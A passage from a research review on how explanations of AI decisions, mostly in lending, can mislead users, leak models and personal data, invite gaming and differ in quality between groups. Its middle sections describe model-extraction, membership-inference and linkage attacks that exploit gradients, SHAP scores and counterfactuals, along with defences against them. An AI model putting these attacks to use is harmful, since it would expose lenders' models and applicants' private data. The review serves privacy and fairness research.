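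First impressions can also make people too confident in a system. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, describes an experiment in which people who saw examples of the system's strengths early were more prone to automation bias and made significantly more errors. A vendor that demonstrates its loan software on easy cases could unintentionally cause this effect.

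### Too much to take in

Overload occurs when an explanation requires more attention than a person can give. The most likely harm is that they miss something important, but they can also lose time. Overload may explain why participants in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' apartment-pricing experiments left mistakes uncorrected.

Anik and Bunt's experiment gives this worry little support. Even the detailed documentation produced only moderate mental effort, with an average rating of 3.5 on a seven-point scale. Participants did read some parts closely and skip others, but they may have been looking for material that agreed with their first impression or just reading the way people read long documents.

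The eye-tracking figures in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* show how far an explanation can shift people's attention. Sixteen hospital staff, most of them experienced planners, accepted or declined six proposed changes to a shift plan, once with explanations and once without. The explanations were only a few words long, such as "reduction of overstaffing".

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
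|---|---|---|
| Share of viewing time on the advice and explanations | 18.7% | 23.8% |
| Share of viewing time on the shift plan | 73.2% | 65.3% |
| Average time on the shift plan | 124 seconds | 104 seconds |
| Proposals accepted, out of six | 4.44 | 4.50 |

The shift in the shares was statistically significant, but the fall in seconds was not reliable. Some of the shift was bound to happen because the researchers placed the explanations next to the advice, which gave people more to read there. They compare the staff's response to the effect of a placebic explanation, but they did not assess whether the accepted proposals were good, so checking the plan for 20 seconds less may have done no harm.

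Participants also reacted differently to these short texts. Three complained of too much information, and three did not notice the explanations at all. Making the text more prominent so that the second group notices it would presumably annoy the first.

### Learning about borrowers from a model

An explanation of a model can also change what people believe about the world. *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) tested this in two experiments, the first of which used a lending game. An investor has 10 units of money and decides whether to keep them or lend them to a stranger. If she lends them, the borrower holds 30 units and can either keep everything or repay 10, which the researchers double. The investor then ends with 0 or 20, so lending pays on average only if the chance of repayment is above 50%.

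All 607 participants played the investor, and the borrowers were real people who had made their choices in an earlier study. Participants saw ten traits of each borrower, including competitiveness, patience and agreeableness. They first made ten decisions alone. They then made 20 decisions about new borrowers with an AI's prediction of whether each would repay, and one group also saw LIME scores for the ten traits. Finally, they judged the original ten borrowers again without the AI and without being told that they had seen them before. Participants didn't learn who had repaid until the end, so they could not have changed their approach in response to the outcomes.

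For each trait, the researchers estimated how strongly it affected the decision to lend. They compared the change in this weight among people who saw explanations with the change among people who saw only predictions, which isolates the effect of the explanations:

effect of explanations = (weight after − weight before, with explanations) − (weight after − weight before, predictions only)

While the explanations were on the screen, people judged borrowers more like the model did. They gave 240% more weight to competitiveness and 95% more to patience, the two traits LIME showed as most influential. They gave 45% less weight to agreeableness, which they had relied on most at the start but which hardly affected the model's predictions. These percentages are relative to the starting weights, so a rise of 240% may not be large in absolute terms. Bauer and colleagues did not interpret the results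 for four other traits, because the two groups may already have differed on them before the AI appeared.

The change persisted after people stopped using the AI. In the final round, people who had seen explanations judged borrowers differently than they had at the beginning, while people who had seen only predictions gave the traits about the same weight as before. Unlike a prediction about one borrower, an explanation gave investors a rule they could apply to later ones.

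This helps if the rule is good, and trainers might want it, since a model can find patterns that experts have missed. It does harm when the rule is wrong, or when it works for the model's task but not for the one the person applies it to. Bauer and colleagues found that changed beliefs also affected behaviour in related but separate areas. They illustrate the risk with an imaginary loan officer who learns that a credit model relies on how people charge their smartphones, and who then judges his daughter's new boyfriend by the same standard.

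The second experiment tested whether experts respond in the same way. The researchers recruited 153 professionals through a German real-estate association to estimate listing prices for real apartments, with SHAP as the explanation method. The results showed confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information more readily when it fits one's existing beliefs. Misconceptions could therefore persist and even accumulate. The earlier working paper of *Expl(AI)ned* describes confirmation bias as an interpretation of the observed result, which was that people adjusted their beliefs unevenly.

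Accurate explanations can strengthen a mistaken belief. For example, an estate agent who is convinced that balconies are valuable might think that one adds €10,000 to an apartment's price. She sees SHAP scores of €14,000 for some apartments and €6,000 for others, which average €10,000. If she moves her estimate a quarter of the way towards each high score and dismisses the low ones as odd cases, it rises to €11,000, then €11,750, then about €12,300. Her estimate becomes less accurate even though every score was correct.

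An explanation that contradicts a belief can also cause harm when people do pay attention to it. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment at a public employment service, where counsellors used a model to predict who was at risk of long-term unemployment. Counsellors made worse decisions when the explanation showed a feature about which they held a conflicting belief. The researchers argue that the conflict draws attention to that feature and away from other relevant ones. For example, a counsellor who doubts that age matters may focus on an applicant's age and neglect his qualifications.

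These findings are hard to combine into one rule. According to Bauer and colleagues, people discount information that conflicts with their beliefs, while according to Wan and colleagues, they give it too much attention. Both could be true, because a person can dwell on a claim and still reject it. The employment experiment is more worrying because it took place at work and measured the quality of decisions.

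*Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) argues on conceptual grounds that when an explanation matches a person's beliefs, it can let their bias affect the decision even if the model is unbiased. For example, a model might predict that two job candidates will do well, with explanations that credit one candidate's doctorate and the other's online certificate. A manager who already values doctorates will feel surer about the first prediction and hire that candidate, even if the two predictions are equally sound.

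### Good advice that people reject

Confusing or unwelcome explanations can also cause underreliance. In Bauer and colleagues' lending game, explanations reduced the weight that people gave to the AI's prediction by 26.8%. People apparently trusted the system as much as before, since they expected it to be right 71.8% of the time with explanations and 70.6% without them.

This figure probably overstates how much advice people rejected. The analysis holds the borrower's traits constant, and people who saw explanations relied more on the traits that drove the prediction. They may often have reached the AI's answer by considering the borrower's competitiveness and patience. Whether the predictions they disregarded were correct also matters.

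Confusion was easier to see in the hospital study, where nurse-scheduling staff worked with forecasts of patients' care needs and staff absences before the advice task. One version showed a single line, and another added a shaded band for the range of likely values. A wide band meant an uncertain forecast, but participants often looked for the band's highest or lowest point instead of its width. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrongly named days, they averaged 0.94 when finding days that needed action, but only 0.38 and 0.31 on the two questions about uncertainty. An information button explained how to read the band, but people who had read the explanation still made these errors.

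With the band, average confidence in decisions fell from 5.00 to 3.94 on a seven-point scale. Lower confidence is reasonable when a forecast is uncertain, and planners might sensibly schedule spare staff on those days. But people who misread the band couldn't tell which days those were, so they had reason to doubt the forecasts in general and no way to act on that doubt. One asked what they were supposed to do with the uncertainty. The study didn't test whether they later ignored good forecasts.

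Too little detail may have a similar effect. Some of Anik and Bunt's participants reacted to the summary documentation with uncertainty and doubt. A person's background also seems to matter. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people with experience of AI were sceptical and less willing to change their minds, while people without it were easily swayed by a misleading suggestion, even when their first choice had been right. However, many participants didn't consider the explanations in detail, so it is unclear how much the explanations contributed to these responses.

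The evidence for underreliance is weaker than the evidence for overreliance. Researchers have found that people were less confident and gave less weight to predictions, but in these studies they did not measure how often a confusing explanation made someone reject correct advice.

### Disclosure on demand, stated limits and guided dialogue

Progressive disclosure, which is meant to reduce overload by letting people open only the details they want, did not reliably reduce mental effort in Anik and Bunt's experiment, although people felt that they had learned more. It is therefore a doubtful defence against the illusion of understanding, because it can make people feel better informed without making the task easier. Anik's project page, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, describes nearly the opposite result, in which readers of the detailed version needed less effort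 and people preferred summaries, but the published paper is the better guide.

Another approach is to state what an explanation does not show. Anik and Bunt suggest warning labels, such as a note that dataset documentation can't verify whether an individual prediction is correct or fair, but have not tested these labels. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) agrees that stating an explanation's scope helps prevent overgeneralisation. For example, a note might say that glucose is the main factor in this case but not necessarily in others. But nobody can list everything an explanation leaves out, and a list of limits helps only people who understand and know how to apply it.

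Adding more explanations did not solve the problem in Xuan and colleagues' interviews. The nine participants next saw all three explanations side by side, which together contained every answer, but many kept using their favourite one. One person had ranked the features from the ICE curves, saw a similar ranking in the SHAP scores, and took the agreement as proof that the curves show importance. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation did not reliably correct such beliefs either, because it never told people why their original reasoning was wrong.

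Research on learning suggests that people give up a misconception more readily when someone identifies it, says why it is wrong and offers an alternative. Xuan and colleagues built a second chatbot, the Explanation Navigator, on this principle. When a user looking at an ICE curve asks which feature matters most, the chatbot first explains why the curve can't show this. It then presents the SHAP scores, which can. In the online experiment, one group used the full version and another used a version that stated the limit but offered no second explanation. Everyone then took the test without a chatbot.

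| Group | Answerable questions, SHAP scores | Unanswerable questions, SHAP scores | Unanswerable questions, ICE curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation and brief note | 67.6% | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that states the limit | 79.2% | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also shows another explanation | 80.4% | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Stating the relevant limit clearly helped, and the second explanation helped further. Accuracy on answerable questions also rose, which would be unlikely if the chatbots had simply taught people to choose "cannot tell" more often. However, people with a chatbot spent about 16 minutes on the study and the others about ten, so some of the gain may come from longer practice. The added benefit of the second explanation is a more secure finding because the two chatbot groups spent almost the same amount of time.

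Even with the full chatbot, people tested straight after the conversation failed to recognise more than a third of the unanswerable questions. Stating the limits also had a downside, as people who had SHAP scores and heard only about the limits rated the explanation as less detailed than people who received no such warning.

The dialogue corrects beliefs about what an explanation shows, but nobody has tested whether it stops people from applying a model's rules to the world. Participants in Bauer and colleagues' study still used the model's priorities when they made decisions alone, even though they had received detailed information on how to interpret LIME. The same might happen at a bank that tells its officers that a SHAP score describes the model and not borrowers.

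Guided dialogue also depends on people asking questions. In the experiment, participants had to ask at least five questions about each of two sample applicants before continuing. A refused applicant who believes she already understands her SHAP scores has no reason to ask any.

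## What explanations reveal to outsiders

An explanation can do harm even when it is accurate and its reader understands it, because other people can use it too. Suppose a bank tells a refused applicant that she would have got the loan with an income above $3,000. Martens and colleagues point out that this also reveals the bank's threshold. The applicant can plan around that figure, but a competitor can use it to copy the lending policy, and a dishonest applicant can falsely report an income above it.

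Outsiders can learn a good deal from a model's predictions alone, so the AI-only comparison matters here too, with an attacker in place of the loan officer. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) review 25 studies of such attacks in *SoK* and recommend holding the attacker's other knowledge and number of queries fixed in this comparison. Many of the studies don't do this because they introduce a cleverer attack at the same time as the explanations.

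### Copying a linear model

Suppose the bank computes its risk score from 20 features with a linear formula:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀

A competitor who wants to copy the model has to find 20 weights and the constant b. Each prediction gives one equation, so 21 predictions are enough, provided that no equation follows from the others. The easiest way is to submit one application and then 20 variants that each change a different feature. If raising the income by £1,000 lowers the score by 0.01, the weight on income is −0.01 per £1,000.

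A gradient explanation shows how quickly the score changes as each feature changes. In a linear model those rates are the weights, so a single explained prediction reveals all 20. The competitor then gets b by multiplying each weight by its feature's value and subtracting the 20 products from the score.

With exact interventional SHAP scores, the competitor needs two explained predictions. If income adds 0.15 to the score of an applicant who earns £30,000 and 0.05 to the score of one who earns £40,000, an extra £10,000 lowers the score by 0.10, which again gives a weight of −0.01 per £1,000. If the two applicants differ on every feature, the same calculation gives the other 19 weights.

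This assumes the bank reveals the score. If it says only "approved" or "refused", each answer shows which side of the threshold an application falls on, and the competitor needs many more answers. A counterfactual makes up for much of the missing information because it shows a point close to the threshold.

### Why complex models take more queries

A gradient describes a model only near the case being explained. That is enough to reveal a linear model's weights, which are the same everywhere, but a neural network behaves differently in different regions.

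Research on this problem goes back to *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018), which shows how to copy a network with one hidden layer from its gradients. Each hidden unit is active for some inputs and inactive for others. As long as no unit switches, the network is linear and its gradient stays the same. Someone copying the network tries inputs along a line until the gradient jumps, then locates the jump by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. The size and direction of the jump give the weights of the unit that switched, except for their sign, which a few more queries determine.

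An outsider who sees explanations can reconstruct a network with *h* hidden units using a number of queries that grows roughly as *h* log *h*, regardless of the number of inputs. With predictions alone, the number of queries grows at least as fast as the number of inputs times *h*. The proof requires that no unit's weights are a linear combination of the others'.

Deeper networks have too many regions to map in this way, so attackers train a copy to match the original's outputs and gradients. The first three rows below come from Milli and colleagues. The last row gives Oksuz and colleagues' account of MEGEX, a later attack in which the attacker had no images to start from.

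| Model copied | Queries with gradients | Queries with predictions only |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer network, handwritten digits | 1 | 784 |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits (95% accuracy) | 10 | 1,000 |
| Convolutional network, small photographs | 100 | 10,000 |
| Larger network, small photographs (81% accuracy) | 2.5 million | 20 million |

For the two largest networks Milli and colleagues tried, gradients cut the number of queries needed to copy the model only about tenfold. Smoothing the gradients, as some explanation tools do, gave almost no protection. Copying didn't always require realistic inputs. When the researchers sent random noise to the digit classifier, ten gradient queries produced a copy with 84% accuracy, while 10,000 prediction queries produced one with 71%.

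Newer attacks use the kinds of explanation that a bank might give. Oksuz and colleagues describe one by Aïvodji and others that used counterfactuals to copy a model trained on census records. After 1,000 queries, the copy agreed with the original about 93% of the time, and offering several counterfactuals per query made copying easier. Another attack used LIME and SHAP to choose its queries, and closely matched a logistic regression on breast cancer data with 100 of them. Khouna and others used counterfactuals to recover some decision trees and random forests exactly. Credit models often belong to these simpler families, so they are probably easier to copy than image classifiers. A thousand loan applications would also attract much less attention on a website that gives instant quotes than at a branch.

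Explanations sometimes help only a little in copying a model. In an experiment that Oksuz and colleagues single out for its clean comparison, adding explanations raised the copy's accuracy by between 1.25 and 9.25 percentage points, depending on the images. In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) regard copying as unavoidable for any model that outsiders can query. On that view, copying is possible without explanations, though they make it easier.

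### Finding out who was in the training data

Membership inference means working out whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data. This matters when being in the data is itself sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with diabetes, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was in the training data also learns that the neighbour has diabetes.

Shokri and colleagues showed how explanations can reveal whether a record was in a model's training data. Training tends to push the model's decision boundary away from the records it learns from, so small changes to those records hardly affect the output, and every feature gets an explanation score near zero. A record the model has never seen is more likely to lie near the boundary, where small changes affect the output and the scores vary more. The attacker computes the variance of the scores and guesses that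 the record was in the training data if the variance is below a chosen limit.

They tested this on six datasets. Half of the records in each test were members, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Data | Model's accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Did the gradient attack work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping histories | 100% | 75% | Yes |
| Texas hospital stays | 98% | 52% | Yes |
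| Photographs, 100 classes | 97% | 29% | No |
| Photographs, 10 classes | 93% | 53% | No |
| Diabetic patients | 64% | 61% | No |
| Census records | 85% | 85% | No |

The attack worked only on models that had overfitted, meaning that they did much better on their training records than on new ones. On the last two models, which had barely overfitted, the attacker did little better than guessing. The attack also did poorly on the image models, even though they overfitted badly, because their gradients varied so much from picture to picture that the variance was a poor guide to whether a picture had been in the training data.

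Even where the attack worked, the explanations may have added nothing. When Shokri and colleagues also gave an attacker the explanation together with the model's predicted probabilities and its error on each record, the attack did no better than with the most informative of the three alone. A service that already publishes detailed probabilities may therefore lose little more privacy by explaining them. The danger is greater for a service that releases only a decision and an explanation.

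LIME explanations did not help the attacker in these tests, but a later attack used them more successfully. According to Oksuz and colleagues, Liu and others used LIME, SHAP and five other methods to find the most important parts of an image, altered those parts, and measured how fast the model's confidence fell. At a setting that wrongly identified 1 in 1,000 non-members as members, the attack correctly identified 22 to 37 of every 1,000 members. A version without explanations also beat older attacks, so explanations account for only part of the improvement.

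The result closest to lending involves counterfactuals. Training pushes the decision boundary away from members, so a member's counterfactual tends to be further away. Pawelczyk and others used this distance to identify members in a dataset of home-equity credit applications. For every 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, their attack correctly identified about 51 members and wrongly flagged 10 non-members. Guessing would have flagged 10 of each. On census and diabetes data, several versions of the attack did hardly better than chance. An attacker may not need to query the model. *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) describes a scenario in which someone only collects the counterfactuals that various customers have received.

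### Explanations that show real people

Some explanations show training records, as when a loan officer sees similar past customers. Shokri and colleagues studied a method that shows the training records that most influenced a prediction. A record often strongly influences the prediction about itself, so an attacker can enter a person's details and check whether that person's record is among those shown. When the system showed five records, this attack exposed 63% of the training records in the diabetes data, 24% in a set of dog and fish photographs, and 21% in the census data. Unlike the variance attack, it never misidentifies a record from outside the training data as part of it.

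People who were unusual in the data were often more exposed. With five records shown, the method revealed every child under ten in the diabetes data. They made up only 0.2% of the records, or about four in each training set of 2,000, so the exact rate means little. In the census data, however, the method exposed 16% of Black people's records, compared with 21% of all records, and almost none of the records of people under 20.

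Counterfactuals can expose real people too, because some software presents a similar person from the training data who got the better result as the counterfactual. Goethals, Sörensen and Martens (2022), in *The privacy issue of counterfactual explanations*, call the resulting threat an explanation linkage attack. A refused applicant might read that the bank would have approved a 34-year-old female vet in her town with an income of £52,000 and a recent divorce. If she knows the town's only vet of that age, she learns the vet's income and marital status.

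Linkage requires no statistics or repeated queries, but it works only if the counterfactual is a real person's record. The record must contain enough details the reader recognizes to identify that person, plus something the reader didn't know. A counterfactual that the software generates by adjusting the applicant's own values doesn't carry this risk.

### Reading an applicant's data from her explanation

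The person who receives an explanation can also lose privacy if someone else gets hold of it. In the linear example, a competitor who has worked out the weight on income also knows that the average income is £45,000, because that is where the SHAP score is zero. If a stolen explanation shows that income added 0.15 to a customer's score, the competitor can calculate that her income is £15,000 below the average, or £30,000, even though the explanation doesn't state it.

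Oksuz and colleagues report that Toma and Kikuchi proved this recovery is exact for linear models with exact Shapley values. Luo and others obtained approximate results with more complex models on commercial services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. The attacker first submits data for invented customers to learn how inputs relate to explanations, then uses that relationship to interpret a real customer's report. Feature attributions can also reveal a person's race or sex even when the model never received it, because other features are correlated with it. *Private Graph Extraction via Feature Explanations* found that explanations substantially helped an attacker reconstruct connections between records in the training data, such as relationships between people in a social network.

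### Better borrowers or better-looking applications

Applicants may also change their behaviour once they know what raises their score. Some changes, such as paying off a credit card, are real improvements because they make the applicant more likely to repay. Changes that improve only the score are gaming, as when an applicant moves her debt into her husband's name. The bank's software may record the same fall in debt in both cases.

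Whether an explanation invites gaming depends partly on the feature it reveals. Paying off debt leaves a person with more money for loan payments. Bauer and colleagues' hypothetical credit model uses a different kind of feature, whether a person charges their smartphone regularly. That habit might correlate with reliability, but adopting it to please a bank doesn't make a person more reliable.

Gaming can hurt people who took no part in it. Suppose a bank has 100 applicants with a savings account, of whom 5 will default, and 100 without one, of whom 20 will default. The bank tells the second group that a savings account would have helped, and they all open one with £1 in it. The default rate among account holders rises from 5% to 12.5%. The bank can no longer tell which applicants are the careful savers, so it may charge them more. If the new accounts led people to save, and only 10 of the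 second group defaulted, the overall rate would fall to 7.5% and the explanation would have done some good.

The bank can't see the difference in the scores. It could give explanations to a random half of its refused applicants and follow those from both halves who reapply and get a loan. If the ones who had explanations default more often than others with the same score, they have probably learned to look better than they are. (Applicants who follow the advice honestly and are refused again suffer a different harm.)

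There is little direct evidence on gaming. Milli and colleagues mention that it makes predictions less accurate, which is a reason to keep models secret, but they didn't test this. Security researchers have studied an extreme form of gaming. *A View on Vulnerabilites*, by Pachl, Langer and colleagues, describes attacks that use explanations to find small changes to an input that make the model give a wrong answer. A copied model would make these attacks easier, since a fraudster could try thousands of applications on the copy without the bank noticing.

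### Defences and their costs

The evidence on copying and loss of privacy comes from researchers who attacked models to see what was possible. It gives little idea of how often competitors or criminals do the same. A bank might never notice such an attack, because the queries can look like ordinary applications. Banks therefore have to guess, in part, how much explanation quality to give up for protection.

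Differential privacy is a way of adding random noise that comes with a formal guarantee about each person in the training data. For any possible result, it requires that

probability with her record ≤ e^ε × probability without her record

and the same with the two sides swapped. If ε is 0.1, no result can be more than about 11% likelier because her record was included. If ε is 5, it can be 148 times likelier, so the guarantee is only as good as the number. When a bank trains its model in this way, explanations computed only from that model carry the same guarantee.

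Oksuz and colleagues report that in experiments by Liu and others, private training reduced membership inference but could substantially damage both the model's accuracy and its explanations. Private training can also move the decision boundary, which makes counterfactuals harder to act on. Its privacy guarantee covers people in the training data and doesn't stop anyone from copying the model or working out a new applicant's income from her SHAP scores.

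Altering only the explanations can reduce leakage with little loss of usefulness. In tests on images, the methods in *DeepLeak* (2026), which include capping extreme scores, hiding some of them and adding noise, cut membership leakage by 46.5% to 95%, with an average loss of usefulness of at most 3.3%. A different kind of noise did little in a test against model copying, lowering the copy's accuracy by less than one percentage point. Protecting only the predictions doesn't work well either. Liu and others' attack remained strong when a defence disguised the model's confidence scores but left the explanations unchanged.

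An explanation may also resist attacks on private records because it describes the model poorly. Shokri and colleagues suspect that LIME resisted their attack because it tests the model on unrealistic inputs, and so misses how heavily the model relies on memorised records.

Goethals and colleagues propose preventing linkage with *k*-anonymity, which replaces exact details with ranges until at least *k* people fit. The vet might become one of five professionals aged 30 to 40 with incomes between £45,000 and £60,000. This makes the explanation less reliable, because the model may approve some people in that range and refuse others. They found that explanations stay better if the bank groups people in the explanations rather than in the dataset. *Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) tested groups of only two. Even these greatly reduced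 the share of counterfactuals that held true, although they usually protected sensitive details better. Grouping also fails if everyone in the group shares the secret. If all five professionals are divorced, the reader still learns that the vet is divorced.

A bank can also give fewer explanations. Limiting queries slows down attacks that need thousands of them, but an attacker can spread the queries over many accounts, and a single gradient explanation is enough to copy a linear model. Switching explanations off does not fully solve the problem, because attackers can approximate them from the predictions. Limits also don't protect explanations that the bank has already sent or stored. The bank has to protect these like any other customer record, by restricting access and deleting them when nobody needs them.

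The bank could instead make each explanation less precise, for example by telling the applicant that her income was too low without saying by how much. That would give a competitor less to copy, but she would no longer know whether she needed another £500 or £15,000.

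## Unfair decisions, unusable advice and misplaced accountability

A bank's explanations can be good on average and still be poor for one group of customers. One way to check is to measure fidelity, which for LIME is the share of cases in which its simple formula gives the same answer as the model. Suppose a bank uses LIME to explain 1,000 decisions, 100 of them about immigrants. If the formula agrees with the model for 60% of the immigrants and 95% of everyone else, average fidelity is 91.5%. A manager who sees only the average will probably approve the software, although two in five immigrants get an explanation that implies a different decision from the model's.

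### Worse explanations for some groups

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, looked for such gaps in four datasets. The figures below are for a neural network explained with LIME.

| Data | Groups compared | Average gap between groups | Worst-served group, below overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Sex | 20.6 points | 6.9 points |
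| Law students | Race | 12.2 points | 21.4 points |
| Intensive-care patients | Sex | 1.4 points | 0.8 points |
| Criminal defendants | Race | 2.4 points | 0.9 points |

Overall fidelity was above 85% throughout, so the average would have hidden the large gaps in the first two rows. The group with poorer explanations isn't always the smaller one. The two income figures imply that this group made up about two thirds of the data, so they were men. With a logistic regression model, the gaps between groups were at most 2.4 points, possibly because LIME's formulas are also linear.

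SHAP showed no gap when it used every feature. Its scores add up to the model's output by construction, so this test can't show whether the individual scores are right. Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, used other measures, including one that adds small random changes to every feature outside the explanation's top five and records how far the model's output moves. If the output moves a lot, the explanation has missed something important.

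Dai and colleagues found significant differences between groups in 30 of 162 combinations of dataset, model, explanation method and measure. Chance would produce about eight, so some of the differences are probably real. SHAP differed between groups in nearly 30% of its tests and LIME in only 11%, but which method looks fairer depends on the measure. Eleven of the 30 differences were in the number of features in the explanation. These may be harmless, since there can be good reasons for a model to use more information about one group than another.

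*Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) is the closest thing to a replication. It also used LIME and the income data, but with a different network and other changes to the set-up. The gap between men and women was about 7 to 8 points instead of 20.6. It therefore seems fairly certain that there is a gap in these data, but uncertain how large it is.

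Mhasawade and colleagues also used simulated data to look for causes of the gap. It reached 27.6 points when the same feature predicted the outcome differently in the two groups, for example if longer working hours raised men's incomes more than women's. Having few records of one group never produced a gap above 1.6 points. A bank therefore can't assume that collecting more data about a small group will fix its explanations.

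The accuracy of written explanations can also differ between groups. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) gave five language models the three largest SHAP scores and other details for people who had received an unfavourable decision, and asked for an explanation in prose. In data on Saudi employees, having one to five years of experience always counted in a person's favour. GPT-4o-mini wrote the opposite in 37 of 39 cases, apparently reflecting an assumption that more experience is better. Because 53% of women but 26% of men had that much experience, the model got the direction of the most important feature right for 37% of women and 70% of men.

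Hiding people's sex and age from the language model would not fix this error, because the experience figure triggers it. When the researchers relabelled young employees as older, accuracy barely changed. The two most faithful models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, had no such accuracy gaps.

Better models' explanations can still differ between groups in what they mention. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added a disclaimer, such as a statement that race and gender had played no part, to its explanations for 38% of non-white law school applicants and 12% of white ones. The explanations were limited to 250 words, so the disclaimers left less room for anything else. Non-white applicants' explanations mentioned 14.7% of the features outside the top three when the model had information about their race, and 28% when it did not. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) also reports that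 the length of language models' justifications and the amount of hedging in them vary between groups. This is weak evidence of harm, since a shorter explanation is not necessarily worse.

Nobody in these studies made a real decision with the explanations. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated an admissions officer and estimated that a fidelity gap could lead to more than 200 wrong decisions among 60,000 law school applicants. This figure is only an illustration, because their estimate of how explanations sway an officer came from experiments on a different task.

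### Do explanations make decisions fairer?

Many people expect explanations to expose discrimination. *Beyond XAI* (2023) cites a survey in which 26 of the 28 sets of AI principles that address explainability also discuss fairness, and *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023) concludes that explainability "strongly supports" fairness. In *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (2024), Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues sorted the fairness claims in 175 articles into seven types and found that the claims were often vague, lacked an account of what fairness requires, or went beyond what the methods can do.

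An explanation that "supports fairness" might help a developer find a biased feature, make an applicant feel fairly treated, or lead an officer to decide more fairly. Evidence for one of these effects is weak evidence for the others. In *Explaining Models*, an experiment with more than 160 online workers, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) found that the style of explanation changed how fair people judged a model to be, and that some styles increased their confidence in its fairness. If the model is unfair, that extra confidence may make people less likely to complain about it.

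Experiments have not found that explanations reliably improve decisions. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) asked people to work out someone's occupation from a short biography with help from an AI. The explanations, which highlighted words in the biography, did not help people tell right advice from wrong. People overrode more of the advice that fitted gender stereotypes when the highlighted words were obviously about gender, and accepted more of the stereotyped mistakes when the words looked relevant to the job.

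A lending model can discriminate through features that look reasonable. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) found in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* that explanations helped people notice when a model used a protected trait directly, but not when it used a stand-in for that trait. In both cases, explanations tended to make people agree more with the model's biases.

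A recent study of parole decisions seems to show the opposite. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 Americans with no legal expertise to make parole decisions on their own, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus a chart designed to reveal bias. The chart showed how strongly the AI favoured one ethnic group and which features contributed to this. The researchers had altered real criminal records so that the same histories appeared equally often for men and women and for Black and white candidates.

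Fairness here meant a small gap, in either direction, between a participant's accuracy for the two groups. The gaps fell sharply, but participants also made more decisions in each successive condition. With four decisions per group, someone with no bias can easily get three right for one group and two for the other, a gap of 25 percentage points. With 16 per group, gaps due to chance tend to be smaller. The last row of the table shows the average gap expected from unbiased people who are right 60% of the time, which was about the participants' accuracy.

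| | Alone | AI advice | AI advice and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy gap by sex | 24.5 points | 17.2 points | 11.0 points |
| Accuracy gap by race | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Gap expected from chance alone | 27 points | 19 points | 14 points |

The observed accuracy gaps are no larger than those chance would produce, and they shrink at about the same rate. This suggests that the unequal numbers of decisions could account for most or all of the improvement, although Daish and colleagues had concluded from a simulation before the experiment that the imbalance would not matter. A new experiment with equal numbers would settle the question.

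Even if the reported gain is real, most of it is relative to people working alone. Daish and colleagues describe the improvement over AI advice without the chart as marginal. A clearer difference was that participants with the chart were right more often when they denied parole (62.8% against 53.5%), but their overall accuracy did not change. The chart did not significantly reduce automation bias: the rate of agreement with the AI's advice was 56.6% with the chart and 58.9% without it. The chart also lowered the usability rating from 72.8 to 65.2 out of 100. Both the advice and the charts were simulated, so the charts couldn't help anyone spot a bad recommendation. A chart that measured a real model's bias might do better.

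### Following the advice and being refused again

Recourse means the steps a person can take to obtain a better decision. The refused loan applicant earns £30,000 and has a risk score of 0.58, and the bank lends only to applicants who score below 0.5. Suppose the bank's model is linear and each extra £1,000 of income lowers her score by 0.01. The bank tells her it would have lent to her if she had earned £38,500, which would have lowered her score to 0.495.

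She takes on evening work and reapplies a year later with exactly that income. By then, defaults have risen and the bank has retrained its model, which now scores everyone 0.04 higher. Her new score is 0.535, and the bank refuses her again. The explanation was accurate when she received it, but she had taken it as a promise of approval.

The bank could have given her a higher target to allow for such changes. At £43,000 she would have passed under both models, but if the bank had kept the old one, she would have earned £4,500 a year more than she needed to. The bank could also honour its original figure for a fixed period, but it would then have to lend to some people it now considers too risky. Printing an expiry date on the advice would cost almost nothing, but would help only people who can act before that date.

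The second explanation says that £42,500 would be enough if everything else stayed the same. Her employer won't pay that much, so she finds a better-paid job elsewhere. But the move resets her job tenure, which had counted slightly in her favour, and this adds 0.02 to her score. She ends up at 0.515 and is refused a third time. She could not both raise her income and keep her tenure, as the bank's advice required. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020), in *The hidden assumptions behind counterfactual explanations and principal reasons*, point out that such advice assumes that a change in a feature corresponds to a clear action in the real world, and that the model will stay the same. Software can easily avoid advising people to become younger, but it lacks information about who can get a raise without changing jobs.

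According to the third explanation, a telephone registered in her own name would lower her score by 0.03. (The German credit dataset, which many researchers use, includes this feature.) She registers one, her score falls to 0.485, and the bank approves the loan. Her income and debts have not changed, so she is no more likely to repay. If the bank was right to think her too risky at 0.515, she now has a loan she may not be able to afford, and a default would probably hurt her more than another refusal.

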